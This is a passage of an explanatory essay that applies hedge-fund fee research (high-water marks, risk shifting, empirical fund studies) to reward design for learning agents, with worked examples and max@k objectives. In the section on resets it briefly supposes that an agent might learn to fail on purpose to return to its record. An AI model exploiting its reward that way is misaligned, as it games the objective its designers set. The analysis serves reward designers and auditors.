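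$$\pi = \frac{1}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\mu - r}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \eta = \frac{q}{q + \omega}, \qquad \omega = \frac{(\mu - r)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The notation follows Drechsler, who obtains the result as a special case of his model. The rate q, which discounts later fees, is the sum of the manager's impatience, investors' withdrawals and the chance that the fund closes for an unrelated reason, minus the interest rate. An investor with constant relative risk aversion of 1 − η would choose the same fraction.

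The manager limits his risk because a gain brings one fee now, while a loss delays the next fee and every fee after it. With no last period, he always has later fees to protect. Panageas and Westerfield conclude that convex pay in these contracts encourages risk-seeking when combined with a finite horizon, but not on its own. According to a summary in Yin and Zhang's *Risking or Derisking* (2023), the same manager with a fixed end date chooses unbounded volatility as the date approaches. A talk abstract, *The Incentives of Hedge Fund Fees and High-Water Marks*, reports that a risk-averse manager with a long horizon also holds a constant portfolio, so the constant choice does not depend on risk neutrality.

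Bounded risk can still be very high. If the risky asset earns 4 percentage points more than the safe one, its volatility is 25% and q is 10%, the manager invests 5.6 times the fund's value in it. The model requires η(1 + k) to exceed 1 for the manager's future pay to have a finite value. With a 20% fee, this means 1 − η is below one sixth, so the manager always takes more than six times the risk that an investor with logarithmic utility, a common benchmark for moderate caution, would take.

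The formula also shows when the limit on risk-taking weakens. A higher q increases π, because the manager has less reason to protect fees that count for less. As the risky asset's advantage over the safe one shrinks to zero, π grows without bound, because a manager who expects little growth has little to lose from a setback.

### A small example for a learning agent

The portfolio formulas do not apply directly to an agent that picks from a fixed set of actions and whose score usually changes by adding and subtracting points. The reasoning about later losses still applies, as a small example can show.

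Suppose an agent's carried-over score is 2 below its record. A safe action adds 1. A gamble adds 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise subtracts 3, for an average loss of 1.2. The agent earns a best-so-far reward with no discounting. We can find the best plan by working backwards from the last step.

With one step left, the safe action brings the agent to 1 below its record, which earns no reward. The gamble beats the record by 1 with probability 0.3, so its expected reward is 0.3.

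With two steps left, two safe actions only get the agent back to its record and earn nothing. If it plays safe and then gambles, it has a 0.3 chance of beating the record by 2, for an expected reward of 0.6. If it gambles first, it has a 0.3 chance of earning 1 and then another 1 from a safe step, which also gives an expected reward of 0.6. If that first gamble fails, the agent is 5 below its record with one step left, too far to recover. The best plan is therefore to gamble once, on either step.

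With three steps left, three safe actions earn 1 for certain. If the agent gambles first and succeeds, it earns 1 and then 2 more from safe steps, which contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to the expected reward. If the gamble fails, the agent can still beat its record by 1 if its next two gambles both succeed. This has a probability of 0.09, so it contributes 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063. The expected total is 0.963, so the safe plan is now better.

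The table gives the value of the best plan from several starting points, with the best next action in brackets.

| Steps left | At the record | 1 below | 2 below | 5 below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (safe) | 0.6 (gamble) | 0.3 (gamble) | 0 (either) |
| 2 | 2 (safe) | 1 (safe) | 0.6 (either) | 0.09 (gamble) |
| 3 | 3 (safe) | 2 (safe) | 1 (safe) | 0.18 (either) |

For gaps of 1 to 5, the same calculation shows that the agent should play safe if enough steps remain to climb back and set a new record. The advantage of playing safe grows quickly with the number of steps left. With ten steps left and a gap of 2, the safe plan earns 8, and gambling on the first step lowers the total to 5.8. This difference of 2.2 equals the difference between the two actions' average effects on the score, which are +1 for the safe action and −1.2 for the gamble. Far from the deadline, this agent ranks the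 actions the same way as an agent with an ordinary reward for gains and losses.

Discounting makes the agent gamble earlier. With a discount factor of 0.95 and three steps left, the safe plan is worth 0.903, because its only reward comes on the last step. Gambling first is worth 0.913, so the agent should gamble one step earlier than it would without discounting. An auditor should check the discount factor as well as the episode length, because an agent in a very long episode can still have a short effective horizon.

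The safe action's steady progress matters just as much. If it added 0 instead of 1, the agent could do no better than to gamble at every step, however long the episode, because only a gamble could raise the record. An agent that has learned all it can from cautious play is in a similar position, so its incentive to gamble may appear late in training, after the agent has passed an early test.

To confine its gambles to the end of an episode, the agent needs to know roughly how many steps remain. Barrett and colleagues' maximum-cut agent observes this number directly. An agent that can't tell how many steps remain has to use the same rule throughout the episode, so it may gamble too early or miss the chance to gamble at the end.

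### When losses bring caution and when they bring gambling

Drechsler adds what happens when the job ends. As in the previous model, the manager is risk-neutral and has no fixed end date, but investors now dismiss him if the fund falls to a fraction C of its high-water mark. He then receives an outside option, the value of whatever he can do next, such as starting another fund. With X for the fund's value as a fraction of its mark, the share he puts in the risky asset is

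$$\pi = \frac{1}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\mu - r}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{X - D_0}{X}$$

Only the last factor is new. The constant D₀ depends on the dismissal point, the outside option and the management fee. If D₀ is zero, the factor is always 1 and the manager takes the constant risk of Panageas and Westerfield's model. If D₀ is positive, he cuts risk as the fund falls. If it is negative, he adds risk as the fund falls, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

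The sign of D₀ depends on two opposing effects of risk. As a fund falls further below its mark, the manager has longer to wait for the next fee and is closer to being dismissed. More risk shortens the average wait but makes dismissal more likely. The manager becomes cautious if he would lose a lot by being dismissed, and gambles otherwise.

With no management fee and no random closures, the manager gambles after losses if g is greater than the threshold C^η. Here g is the value of his outside option as a fraction of what the job is worth to him when the fund is at its peak. The table gives the last factor in the formula when investors dismiss him at 70% of the peak and η is 0.95.

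| Fund value, share of peak | No outside option | Outside option worth 71% of the job | Outside option worth 74% of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 80% | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 70% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

A manager with no other job to go to takes less than a third of the constant level of risk even at the peak, and none at the dismissal point. The gambler changes his risk much less. With a 20% fee, D₀ must be above −0.2 for his future pay to have a finite value, so if dismissal is at 70%, his risky share grows by less than 8% as the fund falls to that point. It can grow much more if investors tolerate deeper losses.

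Lan, Wang and Yang reach a similar result in *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, using a model that also limits borrowing. Their risk-neutral manager borrows less after losses to keep the fund alive. When dismissal is very unlikely, he may instead want to borrow as much as the limit allows. An option to start a new fund also encourages him to borrow more.

Investors can also cause a manager to gamble by leaving gradually. In one extension of his model, Drechsler lets them withdraw money faster once the fund falls below a certain level. At that level the manager abruptly takes more risk, because a shrinking fund offers fewer future fees to protect. Above it, he takes less risk than he would otherwise, to avoid the faster withdrawals.

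The same thing happens in the small example. With three steps left and a discount factor of 0.95, gambling first was slightly better than playing safe. If the episode now ends when the agent falls 5 below its record, a failed gamble removes the small remaining chance of recovery. The value of gambling first then falls from 0.913 to 0.856, below the 0.903 from playing safe.

Now suppose that the agent restarts at its record when it falls that far, and that restarting doesn't change the number of steps left. Without discounting, the safe plan for three steps still earns 1. Gambling first earns 3 in total if it succeeds. If it fails, the agent restarts at its record with two steps left and earns 2. The average is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.3. An agent might learn to fail on purpose, because failing now returns it to its record faster than climbing does.

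Whether an agent has such an outside option depends on which rewards its training objective includes. A standard episodic algorithm adds up reward only until the episode ends, so it assigns no value to anything after a reset, even though training continues with another episode. The agent therefore has no outside option, like the manager with nowhere else to go. If the software treats a reset as an ordinary step and carries the estimated value across it, the agent has an outside option that its designer may not have intended.

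### The dispute over management fees

Researchers disagree about whether a management fee makes the manager more cautious or bolder. The abstract of Drechsler's published paper lists high management fees among the conditions under which losses lead a manager to cut risk. The fee makes the job worth more, so he has more to lose from dismissal. In Yin and Zhang's two-period model, managers also take less risk when future management fees matter more to their total pay.

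Braun and Roche (2017), in *Hedge Fund Fee Structure and Risk Exposure*, conclude the opposite. In their main model the manager takes more risk as the fund falls below its mark, and in their simulations a higher management fee raises his risk further. They describe the management fee as insurance, because a manager who can count on it is freer to gamble for the performance fee. The published version, Braun, Riutort and Roche (2024), has the same title and keeps this conclusion.

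The main difference is that Drechsler's manager is dismissed and loses his fees if the fund falls too far. In Braun and Roche's main model, losses never lead investors to close the fund, so the manager cannot lose his job by gambling. Their manager's fee is also a share of the fund's current value, so it shrinks with every loss. To keep the equations solvable, Drechsler makes the fee a share of the high-water mark, so it does not fall when the fund loses money. Drechsler also lowers the high-water mark as fees leave the fund, while Braun and Roche do not.

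An extension in Braun and Roche's 2017 paper largely settles the matter by adding a minimum fund value, below which investors would close the fund. The manager takes more risk with a management fee than without one if the minimum is far below the peak, and less if it is close to the peak. Which effect is stronger therefore depends on the risk of dismissal.

The 2011 draft of Drechsler's paper is less one-sided than the published abstract. In the draft, the fee encourages risk by draining money from the fund, which lowers the value of the fund's future growth, but it also discourages risk because it pays the manager for staying in his job. In the plotted example, a higher fee goes with more risk near the peak and less near the dismissal point.

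For a learning agent, the nearest equivalent is a reward for each step of the episode. If every episode has the same length, a fixed reward per step adds the same total to every policy and has no effect on risk-taking. If losses can end the episode early, it rewards survival. In the small example with two steps left, playing safe first and gambling first were equally good. If falling 5 below the record ends the episode, any reward per step makes playing safe first the better choice.

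The arguments for bolder behaviour apply less well to reinforcement learning. A management fee reduces the fund, whereas a reward per step doesn't reduce the agent's score. The risky asset in these models also earns more on average than the safe one, so a fee based on fund value can favour holding more of it. But the gamble in the small example loses points on average, so a reward proportional to the current score would discourage it. A reward per step will therefore probably encourage caution where losses can end the episode, though this is an inference, not an experimental result.

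### Fresh attempts

Fresh attempts remove the main reason for caution, because the agent has no lost ground to win back.

Suppose the agent has the same two actions, each attempt is a single action from a fixed starting point, and the record starts at that point too. One safe attempt raises the record by 1. A second would only equal the record and earn nothing, while a gamble would be worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. With two or more attempts, the agent's best strategy is to use the safe action once and gamble on the other attempts until one succeeds. If the score carried over from step to step, an agent with ten steps would play safe every time.

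In a keep-if-better loop, every proposal starts from the record. The safe action is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the safe action is slightly better. If the gamble's chance of success rose to 0.34, the gamble would be worth 1.02 and the agent should prefer it, although it would still lose nearly a point on average.

When only the best of several attempts counts, a good result on one attempt also changes how much risk is worth taking on the next. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) gives an example with two attempts. A safe action scores ½ but has a small probability, taken here to be 10%, of failing and scoring 0. A risky action scores 1 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise.

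If the agent can't see the first result, its best plan is to take each action once. The risky action scores 1 with probability 0.25. When it doesn't, the safe action scores 0.5 with probability 0.9. The expected best score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

An agent that sees the first result can do better by playing safe first and then deciding. If the first attempt succeeds, it has ½ in hand and can gamble for nothing, which gives an average best score of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. If the first attempt fails, another safe try is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the risky action only 0.25, so it plays safe again. Overall, the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.6075. (The paper's last line of algebra has a slip that would make this 0.6025, but adapting is better either way.)

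This agent gambles after a success and plays safe after a failure, the reverse of gambling for resurrection. It gambles after a success because the success sets a floor that a bad second attempt cannot lower. In the carried-over example, an agent that had fallen behind gambled because it was running out of time to catch up.

Many systems follow the same policy on every attempt, such as a language model that answers the same prompt several times independently. In this two-attempt example, the best such policy chooses the safe action about 62% of the time and averages only 0.530 because it sometimes plays safe twice or gambles twice. An agent trained on max@k may therefore mix risky and safe answers at random even when a planned sequence would score higher.

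The benefit of adapting is only 3% in the two-attempt example, but it can be larger. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in some tasks, the best policy that remembers earlier results earns at least 1.24 times as much as the best policy that does not, even if that policy knows which attempt it is on. This bound is subject to a correction that shrinks as the number of attempts grows. They built these tasks to show a gap, so the figure does not predict the gain on ordinary tasks.

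Besides its current state and its place in the sequence, the agent provably needs to remember only the best total from earlier attempts and the total so far in the current one. Leaving out either total can lower its expected result.

To see why both numbers matter, suppose the agent is about to take the last action of its last attempt. A safe action adds 0.5, and a risky one adds 1 with probability ¼ and nothing otherwise.

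| Best earlier total | Total so far in this attempt | Average gain, safe | Average gain, risky | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | Risky |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Safe |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | Risky |

The agent needs to know both its current total and its earlier best to choose the right action. The right action differs between the first two rows even though they have the same earlier best, and between the last two even though they have the same current total.

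Learning such a policy also takes more data. Poiani and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to the number of attempts. A small chance of a large score matters more when there are many attempts, so the agent has to estimate that chance more precisely. With too little data, the agent may miss a worthwhile gamble or favour one that only looked good by luck.

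### Translating the finance conditions

Standard reinforcement learning agents are risk-neutral, so the results of Panageas and Westerfield and of Drechsler apply to them more directly than Carpenter's, which assume a risk-averse manager. Her model is still a reason to be wary of a single payment at a deadline, because even her risk-averse manager gambles when the fund is far behind.

Some features of the finance models have no direct equivalent in reinforcement learning. Lan and colleagues point out that performance fees leave the fund and stop earning returns, which gives the manager in Panageas and Westerfield's model a reason not to reach a new peak too soon. An agent's reward does not reduce its score. Managers can also adjust their risk smoothly and borrow to increase it, while many agents choose among a few fixed actions.

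The table below gives the closest match for each condition. Its predictions apply to carried-over scores and are inferred from the finance models and the small example, not from training experiments.

| Condition in finance | Equivalent for a learning agent | Expected effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| End date | Episode length, if the agent can tell how many steps remain | Gambling when too few steps remain to reach a new record safely |
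| Impatience and withdrawals | Discount factor | Earlier gambling when later rewards count for less |
| Growth the fund can expect | Progress the agent can expect from safe actions | More gambling as safe progress runs out |
| Termination after losses | Early end of the episode, such as losing a life | More caution, especially close to the point where the episode ends |
| Outside option | Value after a reset, if the training objective counts it | More gambling, and possibly deliberate failure |
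| Management fee | Reward for each step the episode lasts | More caution if losses can end the episode; no effect if its length is fixed |

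## Checking the prediction against what fund managers did

In the models, a manager whose fund falls below its high-water mark may take more or less risk, depending on his horizon, the danger of dismissal and his other options. Researchers have compared these predictions with the returns of thousands of funds. Most find that funds below the mark take slightly more risk, but in some years the effect disappears or reverses. Managers also worry about their reputations and about investors leaving, and no study fully separates the effect of those worries from the effect of the fee.

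### The mid-year test

Hedge funds usually calculate the incentive fee once a year, so the end of June is a natural time to see which managers are on course to earn one. Most researchers measure the volatility of a fund's monthly returns from January to June and again from July to December, then check whether it rose more in funds that were below their high-water marks at mid-year. Suppose volatility rises from 4% to 4.5% in those funds and from 4% to 4.2% in the rest. A more volatile market could explain a rise of 0.2 points in both groups, so only the other 0.3 points suggest risk shifting.

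The test compares changes in volatility because levels are misleading. Clare and Motson (2009), in *Locking in the Profits or Putting It All on Black?*, sorted funds by their distance from the high-water mark and found that volatility was lowest near the mark and higher on both sides. This pattern could arise even if managers don't take more risk when they are far ahead or far behind, because a fund that always takes a lot of risk is more likely to end up far from its mark.

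Studying changes in volatility has a different problem, mean reversion. Six monthly returns give only a rough measure of volatility, so a fund that looks unusually volatile in the first half will tend to look calmer in the second. This can easily hide the effect that researchers are looking for. Gadgil and Andrews (2024), in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, estimate that each extra percentage point of first-half volatility is associated with a change in volatility that is almost half a point lower. If two groups of funds differed by 0.2 points in the first half, mean reversion alone would produce a gap of about 0.1 points between their changes, which is as large as the paper's main result. Gadgil and Andrews therefore hold first-half volatility constant.

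The fee itself can also distort the measurement. When a fund is above its mark, a 20% incentive fee takes a fifth of each further gain, and the fee owed falls if that gain is lost, so a 5% swing in the portfolio becomes about 4% after fees. Below the mark, no incentive fee accrues, so the same portfolio looks a quarter more volatile. Clare and Motson avoid this by using returns before fees, as do Gadgil and Andrews.

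### What confidential filings show

Gadgil and Andrews work at the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury. They used Form PF, a confidential filing that large private funds must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their sample has 10,274 fund-years (one fund observed for one year) from 2013 to 2022. The median fund had $1.1 billion in assets, and 63% of the fund-years were above the high-water mark at the end of June.

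Volatility rose by about 0.1 percentage points more in funds below their marks than in funds above them. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 0.2, but its regression table and discussion of the results both give 0.1. Average monthly volatility was 4%, so for a typical fund this is a rise from 4.0% to 4.1% a month, or from about 13.9% to 14.2% a year. The estimate is statistically significant, but an investor in a single fund would struggle to notice the difference.

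An effect this small doesn't rule out Drechsler's model, in which some managers add a little risk after losses and others cut it sharply. If real funds include both kinds of manager, their responses will partly cancel out in the average.

The gap varies widely from year to year. In 2022 it was 0.82 points, by far the largest. In 2020 it reversed, and volatility rose by 0.28 points more in funds above their marks. Four other years, including 2014 and 2021, had small positive or negative gaps that were indistinguishable from zero. Gadgil and Andrews conclude that no single period drives their result. Without 2022, the other nine yearly estimates still average about 0.11 points, which supports that conclusion. But a designer who looked at only one year of such data could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

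Managers responded more strongly to their rank among other funds. Compared with funds in the middle three fifths at mid-year, volatility then rose by 0.4 points more in the worst-performing fifth and 0.2 points more in the best-performing fifth. Gadgil and Andrews mention an explanation from research on mutual funds, which are open to the general public: managers at the bottom expect to lose their jobs and gamble to keep them, while those at the top feel safe enough to try for more. The rise at the top does not fit Carpenter's model, in which a manager who is well ahead may make the fund safer.

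Investors' behaviour can make rank matter even without an incentive fee. Clare and Motson cite earlier research in which the top fifth of hedge funds took in new money equal to 63% of their assets, while the bottom fifth lost only 3%. A manager who charges a percentage of assets therefore gains far more from a high rank than he loses from a low one, so this part of his pay is convex too. They also cite a study of mutual funds from 1976 to 1991, in which funds with below-median returns at mid-year raised their volatility more than the others. Most mutual funds charge no performance fee.

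The filings also show some of what managers did to change their risk. The worst-performing fifth of funds increased their leverage (total market exposure divided by the fund's own assets) by about 0.1 more than other funds, a small change compared with the average leverage of 5. The difference was not statistically significant when Gadgil and Andrews counted only assets on the balance sheet, and they found no clear link between leverage and being below the high-water mark. The worst performers also traded less, perhaps because they had moved into investments that cost more to sell. Their returns began to follow the hedge fund industry's average more closely, while the best performers' returns began to follow it less closely.

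A fund's volatility can rise without any decision by the manager. For example, a fund that lost money in the first half of the year may hold assets whose prices then become more volatile. Comparing funds within the same year removes the rise common to all of them, but not an extra rise in the assets that the losing funds owned. The change in leverage is better evidence of a deliberate choice, though only for the funds at the bottom of the ranking.

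### Stakes, lenders and investors who can leave

Gadgil and Andrews also looked at which funds shifted risk the most. The next table gives the extra rise in monthly volatility for funds below their marks, in percentage points. Each row comes from a separate regression, and the figures are approximate because the published coefficients have few digits.

| Characteristic of the fund | If absent | If present |
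|---|---|---|
| The manager owns a stake | 0.3 | About 0 |
| The fund borrows | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The fund uses derivatives, such as options | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Investors can withdraw all their money within 30 days | About 0 | 0.3 |

A manager with a stake in the fund bears part of any loss, which should make him more careful. Aragon and Nanda (2012), in *Tournament Behavior in Hedge Funds*, find less risk shifting among managers who have invested a significant amount of their own money. Among funds ranked in the bottom fifth, however, Gadgil and Andrews find no significant difference between managers with and without a stake. Their data record only whether the manager owns any part of the fund, so a manager with a token holding is counted the same as one who has invested most of his wealth.

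The result for borrowing may seem surprising, since in most models a manager adds risk by borrowing more. Gadgil and Andrews suggest that lenders watch these funds or force them to reduce their debts after losses. The difference in the table is only weakly significant, but there is much clearer evidence that borrowers also responded less to a poor rank. Whether a loan was short-term or long-term made no detectable difference.

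Funds increased risk more when investors could leave quickly, and when a few investors owned most of the fund, so that losing one would do more damage. The extra rise in risk below the mark was roughly zero where the five largest investors owned 30% of a fund and nearly 0.3 points where they owned 90%. This fits the extension of Drechsler's model in which investors withdraw faster after losses and the manager responds by taking more risk.

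The evidence on how the risk of closure affects managers is harder to reconcile. Aragon and Nanda find less risk shifting in funds with little immediate risk of closing, which suggests that managers take more risk when their fund is in danger of closing. *Risk-taking behavior of Commodity Trading Advisors*, by Cai, Jiang and Molyboga, finds nearly the opposite in 1,994 funds that trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. From 1994 to 2008, when relatively few of these funds closed, those below their marks were more likely than others to raise their risk. From 2009 to 2014, when many more closed, there was no significant difference between the two groups.

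One possible explanation is that the two studies capture different kinds of danger. As in the models, a manager who can still save his fund by being careful has a reason to cut risk, while one whose fund will probably close whatever he does may as well gamble. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

### Why the studies disagree

The best-known negative result comes from Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2001), who studied hundreds of hedge funds and futures funds. They found that managers' risk-taking depended on their rank but not on whether they were above or below the high-water mark. They argued that career concerns limited risk-taking, because taking excessive risk and falling behind other funds both made a fund more likely to close.

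Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies identified funds below the mark. Databases do not record the mark, and a fund may have several marks because investors who joined at different times bought in at different values. According to *Compensation Options, Managerial Incentives, and Risk Taking in Hedge Funds* (Holland, Kazemi and Li, 2010), the 2001 study treated any fund with a positive return for the year as above its mark. A fund that lost 30% one year and gained 5% the next would count as above its mark, although it would still be more than 26% below its old peak. Mistakes like this mix funds above and below the mark, which makes any difference between the two groups harder to see.

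Later estimates are better, but each has its own weakness. Gadgil and Andrews track the highest year-end value and assume each fund starts at its peak. A fund that entered their data after a large loss would appear to be at its mark when it was far below it. They also have to estimate a mark for every fund, whether or not its contract includes one. About 85% of the funds in one commercial database had a high-water mark in 2020, so some of the funds in their sample probably did not.

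Holland and colleagues set each fund's mark at its highest value of the past three years and counted the fund as below the mark only if it had fallen more than 10%. In 6,419 observations from 1994 to 2008, volatility rose 0.064 standard deviations more in small funds below the mark than in funds close to it. The difference was not significant for large funds. When they moved the cut-off from 10% to 5%, the effect was no longer significant in versions that also included other measures of performance. They say they can't tell whether the changes are big enough to worry investors.

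Clare and Motson find a pattern that a simple split between above and below would hide. They used 4,990 funds from 1994 to 2007 and compared each one with others that followed the same strategy. Overall, the odds of an above-median increase in risk were about 10% higher for funds below the mark than for those above it. For funds with below-median returns, the odds were about 31% higher. When they divided the funds more finely by distance from the mark, the picture changed:

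| Position at the end of June | Change in risk relative to similar funds |
|---|---|
| More than 15% above the mark | Lower |
| From 5% above to 10% below | Higher |
| From 10% to 20% below | Lower |

Managers who were close to earning a fee took more risk, and those who had fallen well short took less. Small funds cut their risk more than large ones when they were 10% to 20% below their high-water mark, which Clare and Motson attribute to the threat of closure. Cai and colleagues find a similar pattern in futures funds. When they ranked funds by their position relative to the mark, every tenth in the bottom half except the lowest raised its risk more than the typical fund.

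This contradicts Holland and colleagues, who find that small funds raise their risk when they are more than 10% below the mark. The two teams used different databases. Holland and colleagues required several years of past returns, which excludes funds that failed early, and they used returns after fees, so part of the rise in risk they measured below the mark may be an accounting effect. When Clare and Motson moved the checkpoint from June to August, the caution far below the mark disappeared, and managers at every level below it took more risk. With only four months left, a manager has less time to recover safely, like the agent in the small example that starts to gamble as its deadline approaches.

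Much of this research also relies on commercial databases, to which funds report voluntarily. Gadgil and Andrews cite earlier research finding that managers withhold or smooth poor returns. Smoothing makes a fund's returns look less volatile just when its manager may be taking more risk. Cai and colleagues note that failing funds often don't report their last few months, which are likely to be their most volatile. Both practices would hide gambling after losses. Form PF avoids most of these problems because it is compulsory and confidential, although Gadgil and Andrews drop any fund-year with a missing month.

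But the confidential filings cover much larger funds, with median assets of $1.1 billion, compared with $67 million in Holland and colleagues' sample and $29 million in Cai and colleagues'. So we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from more honest reporting and how much from studying a different part of the industry. Both studies of smaller funds find that risk shifting weakens as funds grow, but Gadgil and Andrews still find it among very large funds, so size does not explain everything.

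| Study | Sample | How it estimates the mark | Response of funds below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, Goetzmann and Park | Hundreds of hedge and futures funds | Zero return for the year | None found |
| Clare and Motson | 4,990 hedge funds, 1994–2007 | Highest past value | Slightly more risk overall, less if 10% to 20% below |
| Holland and colleagues | 6,419 observations, 1994–2008 | 90% of the three-year peak | More risk in small funds |
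| Cai and colleagues | 1,994 futures funds, 1994–2014 | Highest past value | More risk up to 2008, no clear change after |
| Gadgil and Andrews | 10,274 fund-years, 2013–2022 | Highest year-end value | Volatility up by 0.1 points more |

Even a small response can hurt investors. Cai and colleagues studied futures funds that raised their risk after falling below their marks, and estimated what would have happened if their market exposure had stayed the same. From 1994 to 2008, the extra risk earned these managers additional fees of about 0.25% of assets a year, while it lowered investors' Sharpe ratio (the return above a safe interest rate, divided by volatility) by 4.5%. These estimates cover only funds that raised their risk, so the average effect across all funds below their marks would be smaller.

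### Records that carry over and records that reset

The most useful comparison for a reward designer is between funds with a high-water mark and funds that pay a performance fee without one. Both contracts are convex within a single year, but only the high-water mark carries this year's loss into the next. Without it, a manager who loses 20% this year can earn fees next year on any gain from the lower value. Aragon and Nanda find that managers are significantly less likely to raise their risk after poor results when their pay depends on a high-water mark.

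The agent from the earlier example, which is 2 points below its record with four steps left, faces the same difference. The safe action adds 1, while the gamble adds 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise subtracts 3. Suppose the designer resets the record to the current score after the next step. If the agent plays safe, it earns nothing on this step and a total of 3 on the three steps after the reset. If it gambles, it earns 1 on this step with probability 0.3, and the later steps are worth 3 even if the gamble fails. Gambling is therefore worth 3.3, compared with 3 for playing safe.

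If the record carries over, playing safe on all four steps earns 2. Gambling first is worth only 1.33, because a failure leaves the agent 5 points below its record with three steps to go. The agent should gamble if the record resets and play safe if it doesn't. In most reinforcement learning tasks, both the score and the record reset when an episode ends. A loss on the last step then doesn't reduce later rewards, just as a loss in December costs a manager less without a high-water mark.

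Aragon and Nanda's result supports this reasoning but does not prove that the contract causes the caution, because managers and investors choose their contracts, and a careful or skilled manager may be more willing to accept a high-water mark. Agarwal, Daniel and Naik, in *Role of managerial incentives and discretion in hedge fund performance*, find that funds with high-water marks perform better, as do funds in which the managers own a larger share. The fee percentage alone does not explain performance. The better performance could come from the contracts themselves or from better managers being the ones who sign them.

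On Wikifolio, a German trading website, private and professional traders run model portfolios that other people can follow by buying certificates. The trader earns a fee of 5% to 30% on gains above the portfolio's high-water mark, but at the end of each year the site resets the mark to the portfolio's current value. *The higher you fly, the harder you try not to fall* (Scheckenbach, Wimmer and Dorfleitner, 2021) finds that traders reduce their risk as they approach the mark.

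The article is also a chapter of Scheckenbach's dissertation, *Behavioral and environmental aspects of digital finance applications* (2021), which describes the data in detail. The sample covers 15,636 portfolios run by 7,091 traders between April 2012 and April 2016, with about a million weekly observations. The researchers knew each portfolio's actual high-water mark, so they didn't have to estimate it. They compared each portfolio with itself over time, measuring risk by the volatility of daily returns within each week and controlling for the previous week's volatility.

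They take the result as evidence that traders protect their future fees, in line with Panageas and Westerfield's model of a manager with no end date. But that model predicts constant risk, whereas these traders took more risk the further they were below the high-water mark. Their behavior is closer to that of a manager with a good outside option in Drechsler's model. Wikifolio traders have such an option because they can run several portfolios at once and start new ones, and Scheckenbach finds that the value of a trader's other portfolios affects the risk in each.

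But the fee may not be the main cause. Only 27% of the weekly observations come from portfolios that were open to investors, and the others could not earn a fee. The regression estimates a separate effect for the open portfolios, so the main coefficient describes traders who were not yet eligible for payment. They may have been protecting a good track record to attract followers. Volatile periods also tend to leave a portfolio far below its peak, and if the volatility lasts several weeks, risk will look higher when the portfolio is far below its peak even if the trader does nothing.

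Doering and Jonen (2018) studied the same website and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Scheckenbach, they found that traders took more risk as they approached the mark, holding less cash and concentrating their investments, especially in the last quarter of the year. The yearly reset could explain the timing, because in December a trader just below the mark has a last chance to earn this year's fee, and a loss will not count against next year's. The two studies measure risk differently and control for different things, so their disagreement remains unresolved.

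### What an agent has that a manager lacks

A controlled experiment could isolate the contract's effect on risk-taking by randomly assigning people to a high-water-mark fee, a fee that restarts each period or a fixed wage, and then giving them all the same choices between safe and risky bets. None of the studies above did this. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020) ran an experiment on copy trading, in which investors can copy other people's trades. People took significantly more risk when they saw how well others had done, and more still when they could copy them. The experiment did not vary pay, but it shows that a public trading site can encourage risk-taking independently of any fee.

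The field evidence is a reason to expect that distance below a record will affect a trained agent's behaviour, but it is a weak guide to the size of the effect. The restraints on a manager include his reputation, his own money in the fund and lenders who limit his borrowing. A trained policy has none of these unless the designer supplies them. It may also be able to switch from the safest available action to the riskiest in a single step. The effect could therefore be much larger than 0.1 percentage points of volatility.

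Other differences suggest that an agent might take less risk than fund managers did. Managers respond more to their rank than to the high-water mark, and part of the risk shifting among funds below their marks may be a response to low rank. An agent that trains alone on its own record has no rivals and no investors to attract. It may also never discover during training that gambling increases its reward.

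Cai and colleagues compared managers who trade by their own judgement with managers who follow an algorithm, and found significantly less risk shifting among those who follow an algorithm. These algorithms trade by fixed technical rules, and the study gives no indication that anyone trained them to maximize the fee, so the result doesn't show that software in general avoids the problem. If gambling below the record earns a reinforcement learning agent more reward, training will tend to produce that behavior.

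An auditor can also measure an agent's behaviour far more accurately than researchers can measure a fund manager's. The training software stores the exact record and logs the actions the agent chose, so the auditor doesn't have to infer risk from six monthly returns. The auditor can start the agent at randomly chosen distances below its record and keep everything else the same. Cautious and reckless agents then no longer sort themselves into different groups, so any difference in how often the agent gambles must come from the distance.

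## Deciding whether risk-seeking is wanted

Risk-seeking can be desirable when attempts use few resources and only the best one counts. Widely varying outcomes are then an advantage, and a policy with a poor average may still be the right one.

*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two policies. One scores 6 every time. The other averages 5, but the better of two attempts averages 7.5, as it would if the policy scored 0 or 10 with equal probability. Ordinary training favors the steady policy, but someone who makes two attempts and keeps the better one should prefer the erratic policy.

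Researchers have developed several training methods to encourage risk-taking in tasks of this kind, such as searching for a faster program or a better mathematical construction.

### Learning from the top share

Petersen, Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Symbolic Regression*, trained a neural network to write formulas that fit a set of data points. Only the best formula mattered, so they replaced the average score with the average of the top share:

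$$J = E[R \mid R \ge R_\varepsilon]$$

Here R is the score of an attempt, and $R_\varepsilon$ is the threshold that a fraction ε of attempts reach. Suppose the network writes 1,000 formulas and ε is 5%. The algorithm finds the score that separates the best 50 from the rest and makes each of those 50 more likely in proportion to how far it exceeds that score. The other 950 have no effect. Financial risk managers use the mirror image of this objective, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, to measure how bad losses could become.

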